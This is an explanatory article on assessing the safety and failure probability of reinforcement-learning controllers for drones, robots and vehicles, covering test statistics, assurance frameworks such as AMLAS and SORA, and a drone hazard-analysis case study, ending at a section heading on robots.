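# Safety requirements and failure-probability assessment for deep reinforcement learning in cars, robots, drones and medical devices

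## How a learned controller works and what its failure probability means

Deep reinforcement learning produces control software by trial and error, so engineers do not have to write a rule for every situation. They let a neural network act, score the results, and adjust the network so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers have applied the method to cars, walking robots, drones, energy systems and drug dosing. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* that the method is most appealing where nobody has a good explicit model of how the machine and its surroundings affect each other.

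Learned controllers are hard to certify. An engineer can check a conventional flight controller against a specification, equation by equation, but a trained network is a large table of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from those weights how a drone will respond to a tree at dusk. Much of the evidence for safety therefore comes from running the controller and counting failures, which is weaker evidence than people tend to assume.

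### Learning to fly past a tree

For example, a delivery drone has to cross a park with a tree in the way. Fifty times a second, its sensors produce an *observation*, which consists of the distances to nearby surfaces, the drone's speed and tilt, and the bearing of the destination. The trained network, called the *policy*, turns that observation into an *action*, which here is a commanded thrust and tilt. The drone moves, a new observation arrives, and the loop repeats until the drone lands, hits something or runs out of time. One complete run is called a *rollout* or *episode*.

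The designers also write a *reward* function, a rule that assigns a number to every step. The drone might earn one point per metre of progress and lose many points for touching a branch. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Training adjusts the weights to maximize the expected return.

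At the start the weights are random and the simulated drone falls. The training program runs a batch of episodes, compares the return that followed each action with the typical return for that situation, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actions that did better more likely. After enough rounds the drone swerves around the trunk, though nobody programmed it to. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return. Imrie and colleagues used an algorithm of this kind for a simulated delivery vehicle on wheels. Its policy takes 48 range readings and returns two wheel speeds. The vehicle receives a positive reward for getting closer to the goal, and penalties of 10 for hitting an obstacle and 0.1 for being inside a hazardous zone.

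Most training happens in a simulator, because a simulated crash damages nothing and the program can restart immediately. The trained policy then runs on real hardware, where gusts, sensor noise and motor lag never quite match the simulated ones. Engineers call this mismatch the *sim-to-real gap*.

### How a good average hides a crash

Expected return is an average, so a policy can score well despite a rare disaster. Suppose one drone policy stays well clear of the tree, earns 90 points on every flight and never crashes. Another flies close to the trunk, earns 100 points on 999 flights out of 1,000, and scores −1,000 on the one flight that crashes. The second policy averages 98.9 points, so it ranks higher under the training objective. To reverse the ranking, the crash would have to score below −9,900. But with a very large penalty, staying on the ground may score best early in training, when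 most attempts end in the tree.

Averages can also hide unsafe missions in testing. One safety requirement for the wheeled vehicle was that it should not spend more than 20 timesteps in a hazardous zone. Imrie and colleagues report an average of 15.51 across random trials, which is under the limit, but the average would be almost the same if 70% of missions spent 5 timesteps in the zone and 30% spent 40, double the limit. For a similar reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) keeps its safety score for software agents built on language models out of the overall reliability average. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still average well.

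### Why a physical mistake costs so much

A poor move in a video game loses points, but a poor move by a drone can cause a collision. A 10-kilogram drone at 15 metres per second carries about 1,100 joules, the energy it would gain by falling 11.5 metres, and doubling its speed quadruples that energy. In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, a study of learned controllers for underwater vehicles, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024) contrast games, where an agent can fail and replay, with vehicles and power systems, where it cannot. Similarly, a dose of insulin cannot be taken back out of the body.

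Human supervision gives limited protection because people may not react in time. If a drone flying at 15 metres per second detects a tree 30 metres ahead, it has two seconds before impact. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes almost 19 metres, so it must start within 0.75 seconds. A remote pilot watching one screen would probably brake too late, and a pilot watching ten certainly would.

An operator with 500 drones installs the same policy on all of them, whereas 500 human pilots would have different habits. If that policy misreads a bare winter branch against a low sun, every drone has the same fault, and many may encounter those conditions on the same afternoon. In a fleet this size, even rare failures happen regularly. If each drone makes 20 flights a day and the policy crashes once in 1,000 flights, the fleet has about ten crashes a day.

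### What the number refers to

A *failure probability* is meaningful only if the *failure event* is defined precisely enough that two people watching the same run would agree on whether it occurred. "Unsafe flight" is too vague, but "contact with any object at more than half a metre per second before landing" is precise enough, although it leaves open whether a leaf counts as an object. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, then at DeepMind, counted a simulated humanoid as having fallen if its head dropped below a set height.

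The *operating distribution* describes how often each situation and disturbance occurs in real use, such as the share of flights that encounter a tree, gusty wind or low sun. Dong and colleagues call it the operational profile, an older term from software engineering. The *operational design domain* (ODD), by contrast, is the range of conditions in which a system is approved or claimed to work. An ODD might allow wind of up to 10 metres per second, while the operating distribution describes how often flights take place in wind of 9 metres per second. That frequency can be quite different in two cities with the same ODD.

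Uesato and colleagues write X for the starting conditions of a run, drawn from the operating distribution, and Z for all the remaining randomness. The function c(X, Z) equals 1 if the failure event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the failure probability is its expected value, p = E[c(X, Z)]. If X comes from a different distribution, p changes even if the network's weights stay the same. For example, the wheeled vehicle hit the obstacle in 5.4% of 500 trials with random starting positions and in 7.6% of 250 trials that began right beside the obstacle.

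Estimating p is different from searching for failures. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks: finding any failure (*falsification*), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A crash found by falsification proves that the policy can crash. But falsification chooses its test conditions deliberately, so the fraction of its tests that end in failure can't be used to estimate the failure rate in service.

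### Per flight, per hour, per mile

Failure rates are reported in different units that cannot be compared directly. Dong and colleagues list failures per demand for traditional safety software, per image for a classifier, and per random starting state for a learned controller. Aviation measures failures by the hour, and Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

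Suppose the drone's failure probability is 0.001 per flight, and that a typical flight lasts six minutes and covers three miles. Ten flights make an hour, so the rate is about 0.01 per flight hour. Dividing by three miles gives about 0.00033 per mile, or one crash in 3,000 miles. "One in a thousand", "one in a hundred" and "one in three thousand" all describe the same drone. Only the hourly figure can stand beside the aviation target, and it is ten million times worse. (The target is meant for large passenger aircraft, so a small drone need not meet it. The comparison only shows how far apart two respectable-sounding numbers can be.)

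The conversion assumes typical flights. If nearly all crashes happen during landing, doubling the length of each flight halves the rate per mile without making any flight safer. For much the same reason, a rate per mile measured on motorways is a poor estimate of the rate on city streets.

Sometimes a requirement for the whole machine is converted into one for a single component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car that must recognise stop signs. It starts with the number of missed signs that would be tolerable per 1,000 miles, then accounts for how many signs a car meets over that distance and how many camera frames show each sign as the car approaches. The resulting requirement is correct detection in 95% of frames where a stop sign stands within 80 metres. Missing 5% of signs would be alarming, but missing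 a sign in 5% of frames may be acceptable because the car sees each sign in many frames, provided the misses do not all fall on the same sign.

### The policy is only one part of the drone

Most real machines combine a policy with other components. The drone might carry a *runtime shield*, a separate component that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones, for instance by braking whenever a range sensor detects an object too close. If the policy alone would hit something on 0.001 of flights, the shield prevents 90% of those collisions, and motor and battery faults bring the drone down on another 0.0002 of flights, then the system's failure probability is 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.0002 = 0.0003 per flight. Making the policy's collisions ten times rarer would lower this only to 0.00021, because motor and battery faults would still contribute 0.0002.

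The 90% catch rate is the least reliable number here because it has to hold on the flights where the policy fails, and conditions on those flights are unusual. If fog blinds the camera and the range sensor at the same time, a shield that catches 90% of staged hazards in clear air may catch almost none of the real ones.

A policy can also change when it is deployed. Small onboard computers often need a compressed version of the network with less precise weights. Strictly speaking, this is a different policy, so test results for the full-precision network may not apply to it. Paterson and colleagues call for repeating the verification on the hardware that will run the policy.

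### How many clean runs are enough

The simplest test result is a run of flights without a crash. If each flight independently has a failure probability of p, the probability that n flights all finish without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. A drone that crashes on 5% of flights has about a 60% chance of completing ten flights without a crash, so ten clean flights are weak evidence against a 5% crash rate.

To rule out a failure probability of p or worse at confidence 1 − δ, the tester wants a clean record to be rare for any policy that bad, with a chance of at most δ:

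(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. For p = 0.05 the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 runs without a failure support the claim that p is at most 0.05. For p = 0.001 it is 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 such runs. When p is small, the required number of runs is about 3/p.

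The same formula is used outside machine learning. Jose (2023), writing for quality engineers, calls it the success run theorem and gives the same 59 samples. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, describe the nuclear industry's common practice of running a reactor safety simulation as few as 59 times to bound the 95th percentile of its output.

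With learned controllers in particular, the amount of testing required quickly exceeds any budget. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. Showing at 95% confidence that the car meets that standard would take about 300 million miles without an at-fault accident. In their own experiments, a typical fully trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the training had used. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy by random testing, 36 never failed, so those 36 could not be ranked. Importance sampling can reduce the amount of testing needed by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting the estimate to account for this.

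The 95% describes the test procedure, not the chance that this particular drone is safe. A policy with a true failure probability of exactly 0.001 has about a 5% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. The 95% also assumes that the team tests one policy once. If the team tests 20 policies with this failure probability, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck, and the team would ship that policy.

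### When some runs fail

With k failures in n runs, the usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It extends the same reasoning by asking how high p could be before a result as good as this one, k failures or fewer, would have a chance of only δ. The upper bound is the p that solves

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summing j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j runs out of n. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, a method for testing policies whose code the tester cannot inspect, write the solution as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which any statistics package will compute. With k = 0 the sum shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, the formula for clean runs. A single failure is expensive. One crash in 2,995 flights raises the bound from 0.001 to about 0.0016, and getting back to 0.001 with one crash on the record takes about 4,700 flights.

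The wheeled vehicle is an example of why the bound matters as well as the raw percentage. The vehicle was required to collide on at most 10% of missions and reach the goal on at least 60%. In the 500 random trials it collided in 5.4% and succeeded in 60.8%, and Imrie and colleagues count both requirements as satisfied based on these percentages. The one-sided 95% upper bound for 27 collisions in 500 trials is 7.4%, which supports the collision claim. But the corresponding lower bound for 304 successes is 57.1%, so the true success rate could be below the required 60%. In the 250 trials that started beside the obstacle, the collision claim is also in doubt, because the observed rate of 7.6% is under the 10% limit but its upper bound is about 11%.

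The familiar plus-or-minus interval from the normal distribution is unreliable when the failure probability is near zero. After a test with no failures, the interval has zero width, which implies a failure probability of exactly zero whether the test had 10 runs or 10,000. The Clopper–Pearson interval holds its stated confidence at any sample size and any true p, which is why *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a safe default for pass-or-fail outcomes. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, a robot succeeds in 20 trials out of 20, yet the two-sided 95% interval still extends down to a success rate of 83.2%.

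The guarantee has two conditions, and both are hard to meet in physical testing. The first is that the runs must be independent. GS and colleagues arrange this in simulation by resetting to a new random state before every episode and drawing all noise afresh. But *Physical AI* lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as reasons why robot trials may be correlated. If the drone's 2,995 clean flights came in blocks of 100, each block flown on one afternoon past one tree, and light and wind largely decided the outcome, the test would hold only about 30 independent results. Thirty clean results support an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure probability, which is far above 0.1%.

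The test runs must also come from the same distribution as real use. If 2% of real flights face low sun and the test included none, the drone could pass every test flight and still crash on every low-sun flight, giving a true failure rate of around 2%. More test flights without low sun would not reveal this. Likewise, a bound computed from simulator runs bounds failures only in the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) therefore defines performance over a distribution of real environments and investigates whether combining a few real runs with many simulated ones can still give a valid interval.

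### From the first hazard list to retraining

These calculations are part of a longer sequence of work. The University of York has published a widely used version of this sequence, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and Paterson and colleagues later gave a fuller account. Its six stages cover the learned component. Together with the steps before and after, they form a seven-part lifecycle.

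| Lifecycle stage | What happens to the drone | Nearest part of AMLAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard analysis | Engineers list how a flight could hurt someone, such as falling on a walker after clipping a branch | Comes before stage 1 and feeds it |
| Requirements | The team sets a limit, such as one collision per 1,000 flights within a stated ODD | Stages 1 and 2: scoping and requirements |
| Training | Developers build the simulator, write the reward and train the policy | Stages 3 and 4: data management and model learning |
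| Testing | An independent team runs the policy and computes bounds | Stage 5: verification |
| Approval | A regulator or operator judges the safety case | Outside the six stages, which supply the evidence |
| Monitored use | Logs show whether real flights match the assumed conditions | Stage 6: deployment |
| Retraining | Developers change the weights and repeat the tests | A return to earlier stages |

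This work produces a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A bound on the failure probability is one piece of that evidence. The argument must also justify the choice of failure event and distribution, and show that the test setup resembles real operating conditions.

Paterson and colleagues built AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, where a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, and they say it needs further work for reinforcement learning. They report one use on a learned system that recommends doses for sepsis patients. The first two stages were the hardest, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what an unsafe treatment was. Imrie and colleagues adapt AMLAS more fully. A reinforcement learner generates its own data as it trains, so they replace the datasets of stage 3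 with three plans: one for training, one for the developers' internal tests and one for verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they build the policy. In their example, the verification trials that began beside the obstacle revealed a problem that the internal tests and the random verification trials had missed. Only 57.6% of missions in those trials reached the goal, and the average time in hazardous zones rose to 23.48 timesteps. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to stage 3.

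If the developers go back and retrain, they get a new policy, and the old policy's 2,995 failure-free flights do not carry over to it. The count starts again from zero unless they can show that the change leaves behaviour in the tested conditions untouched, which is hard to do for a neural network.

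## A delivery drone: turning hazards into requirements for training

Developers use hazard analysis to set the limits they train and test against. Aviation has had such limits for decades, and they are among the strictest in engineering.

### From severity classes to three billion hours

To certify a large passenger aircraft, engineers sort its possible failure conditions by the harm they could do, and each class has a limit on how often it may occur. A *major* condition, which clearly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. The limit for a *hazardous* condition, which could kill or seriously injure a few people on board, is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The limit for a *catastrophic* condition, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of its occupants, is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or once in a billion hours.

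The formula for failure-free runs shows how much testing that last figure would take. If each flight hour counts as an independent trial, 95% confidence requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 3 × 10⁹,

or three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a thousand aircraft would need 342.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method gets around this. They assumed a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one unit would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 units, the expected wait would still be 114 years,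 and they note that budgets rarely allow more than ten units.

They also examined two ways of avoiding so much testing. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as bugs are removed. In an older experiment they reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they removed six. A line fitted to the logarithms of the failure rates reaches the aviation requirement once 23 bugs are removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

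The other is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of the program and the machine follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But confirming that joint failures are this rare takes as much testing as confirming that the whole system is safe. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three neural networks trained in the same simulator would probably do worse, since none of them would have been trained on anything the simulator left out.

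Fast simulation has changed some of these calculations since 1993. Ten thousand simulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, would complete three billion flight hours in about four months. But to apply the result to a real aircraft, someone would have to show that the simulator includes every danger that occurs at least once in a billion hours, and testing cannot show that either.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either relax the requirement to a level they can test or give up on measuring it experimentally, and they liked neither option. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise describes scientifically justifiable levels of reliability as "relatively modest". In practice, aviation authorities assign software a development assurance level instead of asking developers to measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. This level determines how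 rigorously developers must write requirements, trace the code back to them, and review and test the result.

A neural network fits this scheme badly, because no requirement corresponds to any particular weight. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledged that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones, and wrote that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. A learned flight controller therefore has to meet the existing safety targets, but its developers cannot show in the usual way that it does.

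### What a drone operator has to show

A small drone carries no passengers, so its safety targets concern people on the ground and in other aircraft. Many authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for operations too risky for the simplest rules but not risky enough for full aircraft certification. JARUS, an international group of experts from aviation authorities with contributors from industry, published the current version, 2.5, as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). EASA adopted the version 2.5 terms in the European Union's guidance through its *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

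SORA has three numerical targets:

- fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours
- fewer than one mid-air collision per ten million flight hours where pilots mostly keep themselves apart, which is chiefly uncontrolled airspace
- one mid-air collision per billion flight hours where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart

An operator works through ten steps. After describing the operation, the operator gives it a ground risk class from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Precautions that make a fatality less likely can lower the class. If the class stays above 7, the operator must seek full certification. A separate air risk class depends on how often the drone is likely to meet other aircraft. The two classes determine a *Specific Assurance and Integrity Level* (SAIL), from I to VI. At higher levels, the operator must provide stronger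 evidence on 17 safety objectives, in areas such as design, maintenance, training and bad weather. The operator must also show that the drone will stay inside its approved area.

Behind each level is a limit on how often the operation may go out of control. JARUS counts a crash as a loss of control, and also a drone that leaves its approved area or that the remote pilot can no longer steer. Roughly,

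deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × deaths per loss of control.

A drone over empty fields can therefore crash more often than one over a city and still meet the same target. EASA's *Comment-Response Document* on its proposed compliance method for high-risk drones contains the calculation for the two highest levels. The last row below applies the zero-failure formula to the result.

| | SAIL V | SAIL VI |
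| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths on the ground allowed per flight hour | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Chance that a loss of control kills someone | 1 in 10 | about 1 |
| Losses of control allowed per hour | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Share allotted to technical failures (10%) | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Limit for each of ten catastrophic failure conditions | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Clean hours needed to show that limit at 95% confidence | 30 million | 300 million |

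Several commenters called these limits arbitrary and stricter than those for manned aircraft. EASA replied that the two are hard to compare. Limits for manned aircraft mainly protect the people on board, and accidents in manned aviation kill people on the ground about a hundred times less often than they kill people on board. At SAIL V and VI, the assumption is that one loss of control in ten, or every one, kills someone on the ground. EASA was less sure of the 10% share for technical failures. It conceded that technical failures may account for a larger share in highly automated drones, but said that nobody has the data to support another figure. It promised to review the numbers after more experience in service.

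The fleet of 500 drones described earlier flies 1,000 hours a day, since each drone makes 20 six-minute flights. At that rate, the fleet would need 82 years to build up 30 million clean hours. Lower levels require far fewer hours. One commenter put SAIL III at about 1,000 losses of control per death, which would allow one loss of control in 1,000 hours. The fleet could gather the 2,995 clean hours for that in three days, but it would have to fly them somewhere that resembles the real routes without endangering the people on them. The example drone, which crashes once in 100 flight hours, would fail this test too.

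### European rules for machine learning

The drone guidance gives the developer of a learned controller little help. The draft of EASA's method for SAIL V and VI stated that it does not cover machine learning. One commenter proposed an exception for learned components shown to have no effect on safety. EASA did not accept the change, explaining that the sentence does not forbid machine learning in a drone and that developers may use the method to show that a learned component has no effect on safety. But the method does not give enough guidance to show that a learned component meets the safety objectives. A policy that steers the drone clearly affects safety, so its developer may need another way to show that it is safe enough. The draft advises such developers to contact EASA early. France's civil aviation authority suggested making this a requirement, but EASA kept it as advice.

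EASA's proposed general rules for AI do not yet cover a delivery drone that flies itself with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. EASA divides AI into levels by the role of the human user. Level 1 software assists a person, Level 2 software cooperates with a person who oversees it, and Level 3 software operates with little or no human intervention. The first proposal, published on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2, but the drone would be at Level 3. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for a later extension.

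In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next issue of its AI concept paper, which extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA still had to reply to comments on its first rule proposal and had yet to issue a second, which will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

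### Listing what could go wrong

Developers can start on the hazard analysis without waiting for the rules. A common method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed at MIT. Older methods such as fault trees trace an accident back to the parts that broke, while STPA treats it as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works. For example, the drone's sensor may detect a tree and its motors may respond correctly, but the drone still hits the tree because the network chose too small a tilt.

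In conventional STPA, analysts diagram the controllers and their commands, then ask how each command could be unsafe. A single network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands leaves them little to diagram. In *RL-STPA* (April 2026), Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues adapt the method for such networks and try it on a simulated delivery drone that takes off, crosses open air, flies through a forest and delivers a package. The simulation uses a model of the Crazyflie 2.0, a small research quadcopter, with laser range sensing, GPS and motion sensors.

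The analysis begins with four *losses*: death or injury of a person, property damage, damage to the drone, and failure of the mission. It then identifies the *hazards*, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. The drone may come too close to an obstacle, fail to reach its destination, or fail to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. A gust is not a hazard in this sense because the designers can't prevent it, though they can try to prevent the drone from being within 25 centimetres of a tree trunk when a gust arrives.

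Each hazard leads to *constraints* on the system. Senczyszyn and colleagues write two: the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it gets closer, the system must detect this and act to prevent a collision. The operating requirements also include a maximum speed of 15 metres per second and delivery within half a metre of the target.

The analysts then divide the mission into three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The policy still learns the whole mission at once, but they can test one phase at a time, which keeps the analysis manageable. They based the phases on successful flights, so emergencies such as an aborted landing have no separate phase.

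Within a phase, the analysts look for *unsafe control actions* by asking the four standard STPA questions. The answers for obstacle avoidance are below.

| How control can go wrong | What the drone does | Resulting hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A necessary action is missing | It does not avoid a tree in its path | Too close to an obstacle |
| An action is unnecessary | It swerves when nothing is there | Excessive manoeuvre |
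| The timing is wrong | It starts to turn too late | Too close to an obstacle |
| The duration or strength is wrong | It turns too weakly to keep a safe distance | Too close to an obstacle |

None of these actions leads to the hazard of failing to reach the destination, but an overly cautious policy that hovered in front of the tree would cause it. Senczyszyn and colleagues state that their method cannot guarantee a complete list.

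### Twenty flights past a tree

To find out when the unsafe actions occur, Senczyszyn and colleagues trained a policy for 20 million time steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. They then placed the drone a fixed distance from a tree, with its target on the other side, and varied the wind. They report running 20 episodes with no wind and 20 at 9 metres per second. The percentages for the other wind levels are also consistent with 20 runs each, and the bounds below are calculated on that assumption.

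| Wind (m/s) | Success rate | Upper 95% bound on failure probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 13.9% |
| 2.25 | 100% | 13.9% |
| 4.5 | 95% | 21.6% |
| 9 | 55% | 65% |
| 18 | 40% | 78% |

With three trees in a cluster and no wind, the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 runs. The flight paths helped to explain the failures, which the analysts call *loss scenarios*. The policy turned the drone too weakly around the cluster. In the 9 m/s wind, it sometimes turned the drone too weakly and sometimes too strongly. In both cases the drone turned in a reasonable direction but by the wrong amount, and knowing this is more useful to a developer than a failure rate alone.

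Senczyszyn and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion that the drone is "safe for deployment under conditions that closely match the baseline training protocol", including wind up to 4.5 m/s and obstacles that do not vary in size.

Twenty clean runs cannot rule out a failure probability of 13.9% per tree, and 19 successes out of 20 cannot rule out 21.6%. Pooling the three calmest conditions gives one failure in 60 runs and a bound of about 7.7%, which is still very high. If each flight passed one tree and the drone made ten flights an hour, a failure probability of 13.9% would mean 1.4 failures an hour. The commenter's arithmetic for SAIL III allows one loss of control in 1,000 hours. (Some of the failures may be flights that missed the target without crashing, but that would have to account for nearly all of them to close the gap.)

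These failure rates are per tree, so the risk grows with each tree the drone passes. If the true failure probability at 4.5 m/s is the observed 5%, and the attempts are independent, a drone that passes ten trees has about a 40% chance of failing at least once.

The experiment was too small to show that the drone is safe, but it did show that stronger wind makes failure more likely. The drone failed once at 4.5 m/s and nine times at 9 m/s. If wind speed made no difference, the lower speed would account for at most one of those ten failures only about 0.4% of the time. The test worked well as a search for weaknesses, but it was a mistake to treat the conditions with few failures as safe.

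More runs would have taken little computation. If a flight past a tree lasts 300 time steps, 2,995 flights would take about 900,000 steps, less than 5% of the number used in training. If none had failed, they would have supported a limit of 0.1% per tree in the simulator.

A more serious problem is that a flight counts as a success if the drone reaches the far side, even if it passes too close to a tree. In the easiest condition tested, with one tree and no wind, the drone had a 100% success rate but came within 0.25 metres of the tree. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that this did not lead to a loss, but it broke their own first safety constraint, which requires a separation of at least 0.25 metres. The success rate would show whether the drone meets that constraint only if it counted as successes only the flights that reach the far side without coming within 0.25 metres of the tree.

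The conclusion also covers more than the tests did. The published results cover only one of the three phases, and it isn't landing, when a delivery drone is most likely to be near people. The method includes tests with sensor noise, a partly blocked field of view, delayed readings and slow motors, but the reported tests vary only the wind and the trees. All the tests ran in simulation. A real Crazyflie 2.0 weighs about 27 grams, so a 40% success rate in an 18 m/s gale is a reason to check how the simulator models wind.

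### From the hazard list back to the reward

The analysis did give the developers specific things to change. The original training had included too little wind, so Senczyszyn and colleagues added a *curriculum*, a series of training stages of increasing difficulty, with 3 million time steps at each wind level. They also changed the reward to penalize flying too close to obstacles. When they evaluated the obstacle phase, they had scored closeness with

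penalty = −5 × (d_min − d) / d_min,

where d is the measured distance to the obstacle and d_min is the required separation. With a required separation of 0.25 metres, a drone 0.20 metres from the trunk would lose 1 point, and one touching it would lose 5. A penalty of this kind in the training reward gives the policy a reason to keep its distance before it hits anything.

Senczyszyn and colleagues do not report how the retrained drone performed, citing lack of space. It may well have improved, but retraining can also cause new problems. A large penalty for flying close to obstacles could teach the drone to stop before a narrow gap and never reach its destination, a failure that the table of unsafe actions does not include. Test conditions are also harder to choose, because the wind levels that exposed the weakness are now part of the training. Imrie and colleagues keep their verification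 plan hidden from developers for this reason. A fair test of the retrained drone would need some conditions that were not in the curriculum, such as gusts that change direction halfway round the tree.

Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. Experts have to divide the mission into phases by hand. The flight data show which conditions are associated with failures, but not why the network acts as it does. A thorough search over many disturbances takes a lot of computation and may still miss rare failures.

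Even so, the hazard list reveals gaps that a success rate would hide. Without the separation constraint, a reader who saw a 100% success rate would have no reason to ask how close the drone came to the tree. Another constraint requires the system to detect a close approach and respond. This suggests adding a separate safeguard, such as a runtime shield, which a developer working only to raise the success rate might never build. The first loss on the list is death or injury of a person, but the reported tests contain only trees. More flights in the same simulation would tighten the bound on the probability of hitting a tree, but they would provide no direct evidence of how the drone behaves when a person walks out from behind a tree.

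## Robots: failures seen during training and simulators that disagree

Rules for factory robots also limit dangerous failures per hour, but the limits apply to equipment such as the emergency stop. A company can install a learned policy on a robot arm without showing how often the policy makes a mistake.

### What the robot standards limit

The main standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. The first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself. The second part covers the whole installation, including tools, fences and sensors. Both set requirements for *safety functions*, which protect people from the machine.

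IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of German and international robot safety committees, lists the default *performance level* for several of these functions. An emergency stop needs level c. A protective stop, which halts the robot when a sensor such as a light curtain detects a person, needs level d, as does the function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. The previous edition required level d for nearly everything. Designers may now depart from the defaults if they do a fuller risk assessment, and robots too weak to do much harm usually need only level b.

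The levels come from another standard, ISO 13849-1. *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide from the safety-sensor maker Keyence, gives the range for each level. The last column below converts the upper end of each range into hours.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper end as one failure in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
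| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

A dangerous failure here means that the safety function has stopped working, for instance because a relay has welded shut and the motors keep running after someone presses the button. It doesn't mean that anyone gets hurt. (The current edition calls the figure an "average frequency" and no longer a probability, but DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, notes that the new name changes nothing technically.)

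Showing level d by testing alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, so engineers calculate the failure rate instead. The current edition of ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) relates the level to how long each channel of the circuit lasts before a dangerous failure, how many faults the diagnostics catch, and whether one cause could disable both channels. This calculation works because manufacturers can measure how quickly relays and sensors wear out. A neural network's weights don't wear out, but a policy fails when it meets a situation that it handles badly, and manufacturers' parts data don't include how often that happens.

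### Stopping the arm without trusting the policy

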